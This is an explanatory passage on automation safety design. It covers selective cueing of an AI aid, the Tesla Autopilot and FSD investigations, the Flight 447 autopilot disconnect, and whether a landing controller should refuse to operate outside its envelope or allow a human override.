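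In the test, Fukuchi and Yamada gave selected cues to 52 new participants and compared them with the earlier 151, who had received random cues. Participants scored higher when they gave the AI more of the images it could solve and fewer of those it couldn't. Scores fell as the number of cues fell in the random-cue group but changed little in the selected-cue group, and this contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

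The result supports leaving out some cues, but it does not show that people do better with fewer cues than with all of them. The two groups took part at different times and were not randomly assigned, and about 40 percent of the people recruited for each were excluded because they failed questions about the instructions. The task involved no time pressure, no moving vehicle and no penalty for a wrong answer.

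The prediction model predicted people's choices correctly about 82 percent of the time, but one of its errors would be worrying in a cockpit. A participant had just watched the AI fail three times in a row and had begun to avoid it. The model still predicted a 96 percent chance that they would choose the AI for the fifth image, so it did not show the cue. The participant then avoided the AI on an image that the AI could have solved.

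Selective cues also make silence ambiguous again. If software sometimes hides a status because it predicts that the pilot does not need it, an empty display could mean that conditions are fine, that the monitor has failed, or that the software has misjudged the pilot. The landing controller should therefore always show which of the four states it is in, in a small fixed place. Selection is better suited to extra signals that draw attention to a change, such as tones or spoken messages, because too many would be annoying and the state would still be visible if one were missed.

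### Should the system refuse to run outside its envelope?

Every signal described so far leaves the decision to the operator. The system could instead block its own use outside its envelope. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, investigated a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a lorry that was crossing the road. In 2017 it recommended that manufacturers add safeguards limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

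The argument for having the system refuse to operate outside its limits is that telling drivers about those limits has often failed. Many drivers in the Dutch road test seem to have wrongly thought that Autosteer was meant for use on a city street. A refusal corrects that belief at once, even for a driver who has never read the manual.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot found that in certain circumstances the system's controls and warnings were insufficient for a product that needs constant human supervision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all vehicles equipped with Autopilot for a software update to add controls against misuse. NHTSA then closed the investigation and opened another to assess whether the remedy was effective. Its finding is broader than the NTSB's recommendation, because checking that the driver is watching the road also counts as a control against misuse, even if the system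 works on every kind of road.

A system can refuse only when it detects that something is wrong. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns this problem. FSD is the more capable Tesla system, and NHTSA says Tesla describes it as SAE Level 2. It depends entirely on cameras and the software that interprets their images, so it is more like the landing controller than the other driver-assistance systems are. It has a function that is supposed to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded the cameras' view, and to alert the driver.

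NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the first stage of the agency's investigation of Tesla's FSD, which began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's records included further crashes with a similar pattern, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

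Tesla began developing an update to the detection function in June 2024 and later concluded that it might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Better detection of this kind would probably not have changed the other six, but both numbers come from Tesla's analysis, not from an independent source. The crashes also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA's documents do not include how often FSD encountered glare without crashing or gave a useful alert, and limits in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes.

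On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency will examine whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. The analysis also includes six more recent incidents that may be related. The investigation was still open in late July, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by Electrek. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, which covered a 2024 change that turned the degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, among other subjects. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, could easily miss a silent yellow message.

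These crashes mean that a lockout on the landing controller is only as reliable as the monitor that triggers it. A rule that blocks the controller above 15 knots would work reliably because a separate sensor measures the wind. If the rule instead depends on detecting a degraded camera image, it would fail whenever the monitor failed to detect the degradation, and the pilot might be less watchful, believing that the system would have blocked the controller.

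### The case against abrupt refusal

A controller that disengages during use leaves the pilot in a harder position than one that does not engage in the first place, because the conditions that trigger disengagement are often the ones in which taking over is hardest. If the controller will not engage at 5,000 feet because the crosswind is 18 knots, the pilot is already flying and has time to plan. If it switches itself off at 300 feet because a gust has reached 16 knots, the pilot has to take over in a strong wind, close to the ground, without having felt how the aircraft was responding.

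The Flight 447 accident began with a refusal of this kind. The autopilot disconnected when the measured speeds became inconsistent, which completely surprised the two pilots at the controls. No display showed incorrect speeds for more than 61 seconds, but the aircraft left its flight envelope before that minute was over. BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events that also included control inputs, training and the design of the warnings. Staying connected would not clearly have been safer, because an autopilot that follows bad speed data can pitch the aircraft sharply up or down. The 30-second rule for reconnecting the autopilot exists for this reason.

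Super Cruise does what the NTSB recommended by working only on mapped motorways. This restriction prevents its use on unsuitable roads, but it also means that the driver has to take over where the mapped area ends. The system gave no advance notice of this handover, and some drivers in Singer and Jenness's study were slow to take the wheel.

Whether to switch off at once or continue for a short time depends on two risks. Suppose a pilot who gets no notice fails to take over safely 5 percent of the time, and one who gets ten seconds fails 1 percent of the time. If q is the probability that the controller fails during those ten seconds, continuing is safer when

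q + 0.01(1 − q) < 0.05, or q < 4 percent, approximately.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one rule does not suit every way of leaving the envelope. At 16 knots the controller will very probably cope for another ten seconds, so it should keep flying while the pilot prepares. If the camera has failed, the controller probably won't cope for that long, so switching to a backup immediately is better.

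A firm refusal therefore makes most sense before the approach begins, and for limits that an independent sensor can measure. Statistical monitors are less suitable because, in the earlier base-rate example, a lockout would have refused about five approaches inside the envelope for every one outside it. Pilots would soon look for ways around such a lockout, and an airline might ask the manufacturer to loosen it. The same monitor would do less damage if it issued a caution prompting the pilot to check the view.

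Even when a controller has good reason to refuse to operate, it needs an emergency override. If the only pilot of a small aircraft becomes too ill to fly, a controller that can probably handle an 18-knot wind is far better than no one at the controls. The manufacturer could make the override require a deliberate action, such as lifting a cover and holding a switch, and record each use. Some pilots would use it on ordinary windy days, but the airline could see this in the records and retrain them.
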